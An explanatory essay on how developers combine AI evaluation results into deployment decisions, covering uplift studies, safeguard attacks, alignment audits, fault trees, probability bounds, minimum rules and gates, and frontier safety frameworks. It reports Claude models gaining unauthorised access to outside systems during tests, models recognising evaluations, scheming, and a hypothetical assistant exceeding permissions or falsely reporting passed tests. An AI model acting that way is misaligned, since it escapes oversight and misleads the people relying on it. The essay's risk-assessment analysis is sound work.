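# Combining different AI evaluation results into one deployment decision

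## What has to be combined, and why it is hard

The *deployment judgment* is a developer's decision, for a stated use, to release a trained AI model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. Large developers run dozens of tests first, and the judgment has to draw on all the results, which come in different forms: a score on a virology exam, a count of forbidden actions, an expert's rating, a record of something that went wrong in a trial. Each result concerns one *dimension*, meaning one property that somebody evaluates, such as dangerous capability, honesty or the strength of safeguards.

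Developers have no agreed method for combining evaluation results into one deployment decision. Some write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the guidance on bringing risk-analysis results into safety cases as "still underdeveloped". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a model from the developer Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026) describes more bluntly how the company arrives at its risk categories: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but complains about how Anthropic applied a biological-weapons threshold. The relevant scores had risen again, Anthropic had judged them still not high enough to meet the threshold, and Mowshowitz could not tell what scores would have met it.

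### The kinds of result

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts evaluations into those that examine a model's outputs and those that examine its effect on people and connected systems. Even if a model can produce a piece of information, that information may not help an attacker, perhaps because a search engine supplies it just as well.

Capability tests, which fall on the output side, measure what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the model in September, gives typical examples. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for notable capability. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Tests like these are easy to repeat and cover a lot of ground,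 but they do not mirror real use. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. The institute also concedes that its testers may get much less out of a model than a motivated attacker could.

Human studies measure something closer to the harm itself. In an *uplift study*, some participants attempt a task with the model and others use ordinary tools such as internet search. The difference between the groups' results is the model's contribution, but it is hard to detect because people vary a great deal. CSET cites a study by the research organisation RAND on planning biological attacks, in which participants' own expertise was more likely to affect the outcome than access to a language model.

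Evaluators use expert judgment where neither a test nor a trial is practical. Anthropic had specialists in chemical and biological defence, who worked on catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1, rate its help from 0 ("no useful information beyond textbooks") to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert). Such exercises go deeper than automated tests, but they take so much labour that testers usually run each scenario only once, according to the AI Security Institute.

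Safeguard attacks test the protection around a model, usually a classifier, which is a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Testers try to get past it and report the share of attacks that succeed or the severity of the worst breach they find. These results reveal little about the underlying model. Anthropic sells the same model in two forms, Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with identical weights and different safeguards. Capability results for one therefore apply to the other, but safeguard results do not. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the surrounding software, where adding the same scaffold raised one model to the top of a measure but left another model's result unchanged.

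Alignment audits look for harmful things that a model does without anyone asking for them, such as deceiving its user or getting around a restriction. Auditors run the model through many simulated sessions and count how often it does these things. The weak point of this method is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that test scores alone cannot reveal how far behaviour in testing departs from behaviour in deployment, so running more sessions of the same kind would not help.

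Incident records come from real systems, or from tests that reached real systems by accident, but the number of known incidents depends partly on how hard people have looked for them. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth case turned up in August 2026, when staff were assembling material for an outside reviewer.

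### An invented example

In the following example, which uses invented figures, a developer is considering releasing to the public a general-purpose assistant that can also carry out tasks for users. The developer has converted each evaluation result into a safety score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the safest.

| Dimension | Result | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of misuse capability | 70% of trial participants completed a dangerous proxy task with the unprotected model | 0.30 |
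| Misuse safeguards | 2% of attacks succeed | 0.98 |
| Alignment audit | No severe act in 3,000 sessions | 0.99 |
| Staying within permissions | 12 breaches in 400 scenarios | 0.97 |
| Honesty about its own work | Score on a test of truthful reporting | 0.90 |
| Effect of long conversations on vulnerable users | No test | None |

A proxy task is a safe stand-in that calls for the same skills as the dangerous one, and "unprotected" means that the participants used the model with its safeguards switched off. Three of the scores are one minus the rate of bad outcomes. The same formula would give the audit a score of 1.00, because it found no bad outcomes, but the developer wrote 0.99 because a finite run of clean sessions cannot show that the true rate is zero. The exact figure was the developer's judgement, since the 3,000 sessions give no reason to prefer 0.99 to 0.999.

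### Scores, probabilities of harm and confidence

The table holds scores, but whoever decides on deployment needs to know how probable harm is and how far to trust that estimate. People easily confuse these three quantities, partly because all of them can take values from 0 to 1.

The safeguard score of 0.98 describes attacks that testers chose and ran. It does not mean a 2% probability of harm, since most users never attack the safeguard and a determined attacker will not stop at one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of fifty attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. Even a successful attack does not necessarily cause harm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for turning evaluation evidence into authorisation decisions, treats failure and harm as separate events, because a failure may be contained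 before it reaches anyone, and harm can occur without a technical failure, through misuse or through the system working as its makers intended. A probability of harm therefore has to specify the harm, the period and the pattern of use, and a score specifies none of these.

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) defines confidence as the degree to which the available evidence warrants a decision. It gives the example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy. One hospital introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logs every case in which a clinician overrides it, and monitors it for drift. The other let clinicians use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend a high-confidence decision to keep using the model.

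It is safer to report confidence separately from the failure rate, because the spread of plausible rates is the first thing lost when somebody writes a single figure in a table. A statistician might object that no separate quantity is necessary, since weak evidence would already show up as a wide spread. Srivastava and Sah leave room for this view and accept a Bayesian probability as one way of expressing confidence.

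Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show why the level of risk, confidence in that assessment, and whether a warning threshold has been crossed must be judged separately. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). That finding is about confidence, and a risk can be very low even when the argument for it is poor. METR's November review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These two findings would seem contradictory to a reader who treated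 the threshold as a measure of risk.

When a risk rating changes, a reader who sees only the new word cannot tell whether the danger has grown or the evidence has weakened. Anthropic moved its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in 2026, citing increased uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. For automated research, it argued for "very low" in February but gave a rating of "low" in August. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had become less sure here too because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart.

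### Why the results do not add up

Suppose an expert panel calls one risk "low", a model exceeds its permissions in 3% of scenarios, and an audit finds 0 failures in 3,000 sessions. These results are hard to add together, partly because they use different measurement scales, which allow different kinds of arithmetic.

An *ordinal* scale puts its levels in order without defining the distance between them, so "low" is above "very low" by no particular amount. The expert ratings of Mythos 5.1 are ordinal too, although they are written as numbers. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help 3, comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and another rated it 0. The average is 2, the level for help that saves an expert meaningful time, but none of the three experts gave that rating.

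A worse problem than the odd average is that the way the levels are numbered can change which model wins, even if every expert's opinion stays the same. If a second model gets 2 from all three experts, the two models tie. But the digits are only labels for descriptions, and the rubric's designers could have numbered the five levels 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10. The first model would then average 4 and the second 2. With 0, 1, 2.5, 3 and 4, the first would average 2 and the second 2.5. The median, or middle rating, depends only on the order of the levels, so renumbering them in the same order cannot change which model has the higher median.

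Verbal ratings have the same limit and often a further one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates expected harm from known misalignment as "low", severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely", and successful mitigation of harm from such unnoticed misalignment as "somewhat likely". The first phrase rates an amount of harm, the second the probability that a condition exists, and the third the probability that mitigation succeeds, so they would not belong on one scale even if each had a number beside it. Srivastava proposes using ordinal grades without averaging them, by estimating the probability that a harm reaches at least a stated level. This works because an outcome such as "severe or worse" is an event, which can have a probability.

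On an *interval* scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but zero is arbitrary. With temperatures in Celsius, for example, averages make sense, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Indices that place many AI models on one line by fitting a statistical model to their benchmark results are usually interval scales. Five-point gains can be compared anywhere on such an index, but calling one model "twice as capable" as another has no meaning.

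A *ratio* scale has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. Counts, hours and rates are on ratio scales. For example, the 3% breach rate is twice as bad as 1.5% on the same scenarios.

Even two ratio-scale results may not be meaningful to add. In the example, 3% is a share of scenarios, which testers presumably wrote to tempt the model, and 2% is a share of attacks, so their sum isn't a share of either. Evaluators would first have to convert both to rates of the same harm over the same amount of use.

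The clean audit has to be handled differently from the other results, because finding 0 severe acts in 3,000 sessions does not show that the true rate is zero. A true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 3,000 clean sessions about 5% of the time (0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05). So with 95% confidence the rate is between zero and about 1 in 1,000, provided that the sessions are independent and resemble real use. At the upper end, a million sessions would include about a thousand severe acts. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the acts are, which the score of 0.99 does not reflect.

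Putting every result on a range from 0 to 1, as the invented developer did, makes the arithmetic easy but not valid, because the five scores still have different units. A difference of 0.01 means one more successful attack in every hundred on one row and four more breaches in 400 scenarios on another. On the audit row, it was a subjective judgment.

### Four ways of combining

Developers and reviewers nevertheless have to reach one decision, and they have four broad ways of getting there.

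The *minimum rule*, also called the weakest-link rule, sets the overall result to the worst single result. A similar rule, the *gate*, sets a pass-or-fail threshold on one dimension, and no other result can offset a failure.

Averaging gives every dimension a weight and adds up the weighted scores. It is a *compensatory rule*, meaning a good result on one dimension can offset a bad one on another.

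Bayesian updating estimates a probability of harm instead of a score. It starts with an initial estimate and revises it after each result using the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the result is if a hypothesis is true as if it is false.

Safety cases use structured argument, which divides the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim.

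For the invented model, the minimum rule gives 0.30 and an equal-weight average gives 0.83. Neither calculation includes the vulnerable users in the sixth row, because that row has no score.

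## First step: work out how each result bears on harm

The minimum rule and the average both treat every row of the table the same way, but the rows bear on harm differently. Someone who wants to misuse the assistant needs both a capable model and a way past its safeguards. An assistant that exceeds its permissions can do damage even if nobody attacks it. A developer has to work out these connections before choosing how to combine the results, and to do that it must first state exactly what it is deciding.

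### State the decision

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that engineers in industries with a long record of safety engineering always begin by setting out the system and its context and identifying what could cause harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how difficult it is to assess an argument that leaves these things open. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the six reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

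The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also wanted to know how long the argument would remain valid, because it relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind would be working to improve some of those abilities.

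A usable statement therefore names the model, its users, its tools, the period and the level of harm. For the invented assistant, it might cover releasing this version to any adult for one year, with its safeguards on and with access to whatever files, email and web accounts the user connects. The level of harm is harder to choose, because the reviewers' definition would exclude the death of one vulnerable user after months of conversation. So the developer specifies two harms: an incident that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million, and the death or serious injury of a user caused by the assistant's conversations.

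### Trace each harm back to its causes

Each of these harms becomes the *top event* of its own *fault tree*, a diagram that works backwards from one undesired event to the combinations of faults that could cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a guide for NASA, reports that analysts surprisingly often define the wrong top event because they haven't checked it with the person who has to decide.

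The handbook's method is to work backward one immediate cause at a time. If no water comes out of a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. If the tap is clear, the analyst checks the pipe next rather than going straight to the water company.

Two symbols join causes to effects. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough. For example, a valve may be closed because of a hardware fault, a human error or a test. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur. For example, a spacecraft's power line goes dead only if both fuel cells and the battery fail. These gates are logical connectives, unrelated to the pass-or-fail thresholds that developers also call gates.

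The analyst can use the finished tree to find the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic faults that cause the top event. If a set has only one fault, that fault can cause the top event by itself. A *harm pathway*, a chain of events that must all happen for a specified harm to occur, is essentially a minimal cut set in chronological order.

Analysts can also work forwards with an *event tree*. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains, they start from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant in a reactor, and add a branch wherever a safety system or an operator might succeed or fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends working both forwards, to explore possible routes to harm, and backwards from real cases, to keep the analysis connected to actual harms.

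Even so, a tree contains only the faults its analysts thought realistic. For instance, the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case noticed that the company's risk categories left out harm caused by misuse and misalignment together.

### Series and parallel

A *reliability block diagram* shows the same logic in terms of what has to work. Parts are in *series* if the system needs all of them and in *parallel* if any one is enough, whatever their physical layout. Suppose part *i* works with probability p<sub>i</sub> and the parts are independent, meaning that one part's failure does not change the probability that another fails.

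| Arrangement | In a fault tree | Probability that the system works |
|---|---|---|
| Series | Failures under an OR gate | p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub> |
| Parallel | Failures under an AND gate | 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>) |

*Reliability* (2002), a textbook chapter, gives the example of a stereo with a CD player that works with probability 0.97, an amplifier at 0.99 and two speakers at 0.98 each. If the listener needs all four, the stereo works with probability 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.92. Changing only the definition of success, so that one speaker is enough, raises the probability for the same equipment to about 0.96, because both speakers fail with probability only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

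In engineering terms, the barriers along a harm pathway are in parallel, because any one that holds is enough to stop the harm. Safety requirements are in series when all of them must hold. The word "series" is easy to misapply to AI risk because people naturally think of the steps in a harm pathway as a series.

The probabilities along a pathway can be multiplied even if the events are not independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the events before it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a formula from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if somebody misuses it. Tests seldom measure such conditional probabilities directly. For example, a safeguard's failure rate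 against hired testers may differ from its failure rate against people skilled enough to use what they extract.

### Let the structure choose the rule

When every requirement must hold, weaknesses that look minor individually compound. Ten independent requirements that each hold with probability 0.95 will all hold with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60. The engineer Robert Lusser developed this product formula for missiles, and *Reliability is a new science* (2026) credits it with exposing the limits of controlling quality one component at a time.

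The answers can be unwelcome. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

When harm requires several barriers to fail at once, one strong barrier can be enough to keep the risk low. Suppose an attacker must get past three barriers that fail with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 0.1%. The probability that all three fail cannot exceed 0.1%, however weak the other two are. The worst result is therefore almost useless for estimating the risk, and an average of the three would greatly overstate it.

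This reasoning is valid only if every route to the harm runs through the strong barrier, and that claim needs its own evidence. DeepMind's argument depended on the claim that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was both aware of its situation and as good at stealth as the most skilled humans. If that is true, evidence that the model lacked either ability would be enough to conclude that it could not cause severe harm by scheming.

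DeepMind inferred the need for exceptional stealth from the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so the CrowdStrike outage is the better evidence. Neither accident involved a scheming AI, but the CrowdStrike outage contradicts DeepMind's premise about humans.

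Evaluators should pool the results of two tests that measure the same thing, rather than treat them as two requirements or two barriers. Suppose the invented developer had split its 400 permission scenarios into two files of 200, with six breaches in each. The split doesn't change the assistant's behaviour, and pooling the files gives the original breach rate of 12 in 400, or 3%. Treating them as two independent requirements would wrongly give a 5.9% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.97<sup>2</sup>), while treating them as two independent barriers would wrongly give a 0.09% chance of both failing (3% × 3%).

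Pooling the counts is better than averaging the rates. With 1 breach in 100 scenarios and 11 in 300, the pooled rate is 3%, but the average of the two rates is about 2.3%, because averaging gives the smaller test too much weight. Pooling also requires the tests to count the same event under comparable conditions. A shared label doesn't guarantee this, because a benchmark score may reflect several capabilities, as Murray and colleagues point out.

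### What can be said without independence

Evaluators often cannot show that requirements are independent, but the individual probabilities still limit the probability that they all hold. Suppose there are *n* requirements, and requirement *i* holds with probability p<sub>i</sub>.

The upper limit holds because whenever all the requirements are met, the least reliable one is met too. The probability of meeting them all therefore cannot exceed the smallest p<sub>i</sub>.

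For the lower limit, it helps to consider failures. Requirement *i* fails with probability 1 − p<sub>i</sub>, and these failure probabilities add up to n − (p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>). The probability that at least one requirement fails cannot be greater than this sum, which counts any overlap between failures more than once. Subtracting the sum from 1 shows that all the requirements hold with probability at least p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub> − (n − 1). If that number is negative, the lower limit is zero. Together, the two limits are:

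max(0, p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub> − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub>)

Mathematicians call these the Fréchet bounds, and nobody can narrow them without knowing something about how the failures are related.

If ten requirements each hold with probability 0.95, the probability that they all hold is at least 9.5 − 9 = 0.50 and at most 0.95. Suppose the year could turn out in 100 equally likely ways, and each requirement fails in five of them. All ten hold in 95 of the 100 if they fail in the same five, but in only 50 if no two ever fail together. If the failures are independent, the probability is about 0.60, which is much nearer the lower limit than the upper.

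For probabilities in series, the minimum is the most optimistic value the evidence allows. A developer might report the "weakest link" of 0.95 as a cautious figure. It implies a 5% probability of failure, but the true probability that at least one requirement fails could be 50%. The minimum is correct only if the other requirements never fail unless the least reliable one does too.

A developer who wants a guarantee can work from the lower limit instead. To be sure that all ten requirements hold with probability at least 95%, however the failures are related, it needs failure probabilities that add up to no more than 5%, such as 0.5% each. Assuming independence would relax this only slightly, to about 0.51% each. Either target is hard to meet. Murray and colleagues describe the same problem in attempts to put numbers on safety cases, where high confidence in the overall claim requires extremely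 high confidence in every claim beneath it.

With barriers, the bounds apply to the probability that all of them fail, and the cautious estimate is the lowest of their individual failure probabilities. Two barriers that each fail 5% of the time will fail together between 0% and 5% of the time. Assuming that they fail independently gives 0.25%, which could be twenty times too low if they share a weakness. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

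### The pathways in the invented example

Murray and colleagues recommend drawing pathways before estimating any probabilities, partly because different kinds of results, such as benchmark scores, safeguard attacks and incident reports, can then be attached to particular steps. The invented developer finds four pathways. The first three lead to the large-scale harm in its decision statement, and the fourth leads to a user's death or serious injury.

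| Pathway | What must happen | Results that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Somebody seeks help with an attack, gets past the safeguards, obtains help that makes the attack feasible, and carries it out | Misuse capability; misuse safeguards |
| Unauthorised action | The assistant does something it has no permission to do, the action affects something important, and nobody stops or reverses it in time | Alignment audit; staying within permissions; honesty |
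| False report | The assistant misreports its work, somebody relies on the report in a critical task, and no later check catches the error | Honesty |
| Harm to a vulnerable user | A vulnerable user has long conversations with the assistant, these make the user's condition worse, and nobody intervenes in time | None |

The events within each row belong under an AND gate, and the three routes to large-scale harm belong under an OR gate because any one route is enough to cause it.

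Misuse leads to harm only if two steps both go wrong, and the original table gives one of them its worst score (0.30, for capability) and the other one of its best (0.98, for safeguards). Under the minimum rule, the capability score alone would determine the pathway's result. Whether the safeguards make up for the capability depends partly on how many people attempt misuse and how often. Murray and colleagues' method includes these as separate quantities, but the developer's table has neither. The trial also used a proxy task, so it did not measure whether participants could have carried out a real attack.

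The audit and the permission test both concern the start of the unauthorised-action pathway, but the developer should not pool their results, because the audit counted only severe acts and the permission test counted any breach. A severe act may also be a breach, so adding the two rates could count some acts twice. Before using the 12 breaches to estimate harm, the developer would need to find out how many could have affected anything important.

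Honesty plays a different role on each of two pathways to harm. If the assistant has exceeded its permissions, a truthful report gives the user a chance to undo the damage, so honesty is a barrier. On the false-report pathway, dishonesty is the initial cause of harm. For example, an engineer might ask the assistant to test a software update, believe its false statement that the tests had passed, and send the update to millions of computers. A perfect score on the permission test would offer no protection in this case, because the assistant would have stayed within its permissions.

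None of the five results measures a step or a barrier on the pathway to harm for vulnerable users, so the developer could not use them to estimate this harm even if every score were perfect.

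## Using the worst result: minimum rules and pass-or-fail gates

The simplest way to stop good results from hiding a bad one is to let the worst result decide. If a model's safety scores are s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub>, the minimum rule gives it an overall score of

M = min(s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub>)

A gate passes if its result s<sub>i</sub> is at least its threshold t<sub>i</sub>. With a set of gates, the developer may release the model only if every gate passes. If all the gates share the same threshold t, they all pass exactly when the lowest result, M, is at least t, so a minimum rule with a cut-off is a set of gates with one shared threshold.

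Gates with separate thresholds require less information than the minimum rule. To apply the minimum rule, the hypothetical developer has to know whether 0.90 for honesty is worse than 0.97 for staying within permissions, even though the two scores have different units. With gates, the developer can leave each result in its original units and set a separate limit for each, such as at most 20 breaches in 400 scenarios.

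Gates can also account for missing results. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes rules for when an AI agent may carry out a risky action. Each gate has a third possible outcome, "unknown", which blocks the action just as a failure does. The minimum rule skips the invented assistant's missing test on vulnerable users, whereas a mandatory gate would block release until somebody ran that test.

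### Why let the worst result decide

Neither rule needs weights, so evaluators don't have to decide how much honesty is worth relative to safeguard strength. The minimum needs only a common ordering of levels from least safe to safest. As with the median, renumbering the levels does not change which of two models ranks higher, provided the new numbers keep the same order and apply to every dimension.

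The main attraction of using the minimum score is that strengths cannot hide a critical weakness. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy. Its mean score is a respectable 0.79, but its minimum is 0.41. They recommend the minimum especially where failure on one dimension undermines the value of another, as when an answer is coherent but false.

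Repeating evidence doesn't change the minimum either. The invented developer could raise its equal-weight average from 0.828 to 0.855 by listing the clean alignment audit twice, but its minimum would stay at 0.30.

Gilda and Gilda treat the minimum as one end of a family of rules called *ordered weighted averages*. The evaluator sorts the scores from best to worst and assigns weights to positions in the sorted list instead of to dimensions. Putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum, putting it on the first gives the maximum, and equal weights give the mean. A "pessimism" parameter runs from 0 for the maximum to 1 for the minimum, with the mean at 0.5. Gilda and Gilda want evaluators to declare how pessimistic their rule is and to use the minimum by default when safety is at stake.

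An evaluator would have to publish the weights as well as the pessimism value, because different rules can have the same value. The median of five scores has a pessimism of 0.5, and so does the average of the best and the worst. For the invented assistant, the median is 0.97, the mean is 0.83, and the average of the best and the worst is 0.645.

The minimum is the most cautious member of this family, but if the scores are probabilities that separate requirements hold, the minimum is the most optimistic estimate of the probability that they all hold.

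### The invented assistant scores 0.30

The assistant's lowest score is 0.30, for misuse capability, so changes in its other scores don't affect the overall result unless one falls below 0.30. If the share of successful attacks on the safeguards rose from 2% to 60%, the safeguard score would fall from 0.98 to 0.40, but the overall result would still be 0.30. Cutting the share to 0.1% would also leave the result at 0.30. The developer could improve it only by making the model worse at the dangerous task.

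That might be a sensible rule for a model that anybody can download, because users could remove its safeguards. The hypothetical developer keeps its model on its own servers, where users cannot remove them. With a cut-off of, say, 0.90 on the minimum, the developer could not release any model with this capability, however good the safeguards.

### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all set capability thresholds for separate categories of risk. Crossing a threshold raises the standard that the safeguards have to meet, but does not normally forbid release. A model has to pass every category, and it passes a category if, roughly, its capability is below the threshold or its safeguards are adequate. Safeguards can therefore make up for capability within a category, but strong protection against cyberattacks cannot make up for weak protection against biological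 weapons. Under this scheme, the assistant's 0.30 would lead to closer scrutiny of its safeguards.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as one that could open up unprecedented new routes. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, and requires them during development as well for models with Critical capability.

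Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels" for AI research and several kinds of misuse, and lower "tracked" levels for some risks. It also sets alert thresholds, which should give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems with opportunities for serious sabotage, and one for automated research. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as current on 2 December.

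All three companies have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's research threshold includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which someone could try to measure. DeepMind's cyber threshold is "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, which no single test can establish. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

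A developer that cannot decide whether a model has crossed a threshold needs a default. OpenAI faced this problem in August with Astra, a then-unreleased model. It concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It then paused and slowed work on the model (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). This response resembles Zabolotnii's treatment of an unknown gate. In September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release.

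The companies also have to judge which safeguards are adequate. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends whether safeguards suffice and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that version 2 of the framework did not yet specify the responses to Critical capability. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. DeepMind considers how widely it will deploy the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and whether other companies already offer the same capability with weaker protection.

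Some provisions let a benefit offset a risk, which a true gate would not allow. DeepMind may accept less security than it recommends if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Anthropic's risk reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and its chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final decision.

Mowshowitz regards this as the central defect of Anthropic's policy. In his review of version 3.0, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he complains that there is "no pre-deployment gate mechanism" and that Anthropic promised a strong argument for safety but decides for itself whether the argument is strong. The same objection applies to version 3.4. Anthropic's defence is that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That supports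 flexibility about whether to stop, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should judge its own argument, and Anthropic suggests in the policy that outside bodies should eventually judge such arguments.

Discretion can also make a developer stricter. Anthropic's policy lets it pause even when no commitment requires it to. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up with development.

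### The same models, ranked by mean and by minimum

Gilda and Gilda tested how much the choice of rule matters on HELM Lite, a public Stanford University leaderboard. It covers 54 language models on ten scenarios, including school mathematics, medical questions, legal reasoning and translation. They ranked the models by mean score and then by worst score. No model was in the top five of both rankings, and one model moved 21 places.

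Yet the rank correlation between the two lists was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order. Both findings can be true because the correlation covers all 54 models, and the top five are a small part of the list. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.89 among 54 models corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) shift of about seven places, which is enough to replace the whole top five. A high correlation between two rules therefore gives little assurance that they will agree on the leading models.

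On a smaller leaderboard, with 22 models and five tests, the top five by mean and the top five by minimum had four models in common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth by mean to twelfth by minimum because it scored only 0.28 on a mathematics test. The models are old by the standards of late 2026. The scores measure capability, not safety, so the comparison cannot show which ranking would have led to safer deployment decisions.

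Gilda and Gilda suggest that ranking models by their minimum score favors those that do not collapse on the hardest evaluations, but for HELM Lite this depends on whether the scores share a comparable scale. The worst translation score was about 0.26 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference version, while top scores on some other scenarios exceeded 0.90. Even a good translation can score low on BLEU because there are many ways to translate a sentence. If most models scored lowest on translation, the "worst result" ranking was largely a translation ranking because translation was measured on a different scale.

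### When a weighted sum behaves like a set of gates

Zabolotnii compared gates with a weighted sum on individual actions by a coding agent. When the agent proposes to write a file, three detectors look for writes outside the permitted area, hidden credentials, and tampering with tests. With gates, the system refuses the action if any detector raises an alarm. With a weighted sum, it adds up the weights of the alarms and refuses only if the total reaches a threshold.

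The 174 constructed cases consisted of 87 faulty actions and 87 harmless ones. The weighted sum used weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, all taken from a software vendor's introductory example. It let through 56 of the 63 actions that it should have blocked and all 24 that should have gone to a human reviewer. This happened because no single weight reaches 0.6, so one alarm alone can never stop an action.

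Lowering the threshold to 0.25 solves this, because even the alarm with the smallest weight is then enough. Zabolotnii proves the general result for detectors that give only yes-or-no answers. If each detector is the only one to fire in at least one case, the weighted sum makes the same decisions as the gates in every case if and only if its threshold is positive and no greater than the smallest weight, so that any one alarm is enough whatever the other detectors report.

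Zabolotnii tested 114 configurations, combining the six possible orders of the weights with nineteen thresholds. Five of the thresholds were 0.25 or lower, so 6 × 5 = 30 configurations matched the gates. The fraction that matched, 30 of 114, depends entirely on the thresholds he chose, and he does not offer it as an estimate of how often real systems go wrong. The practical advantage of gates is that they prevent anyone from accidentally allowing compensation when setting the weights.

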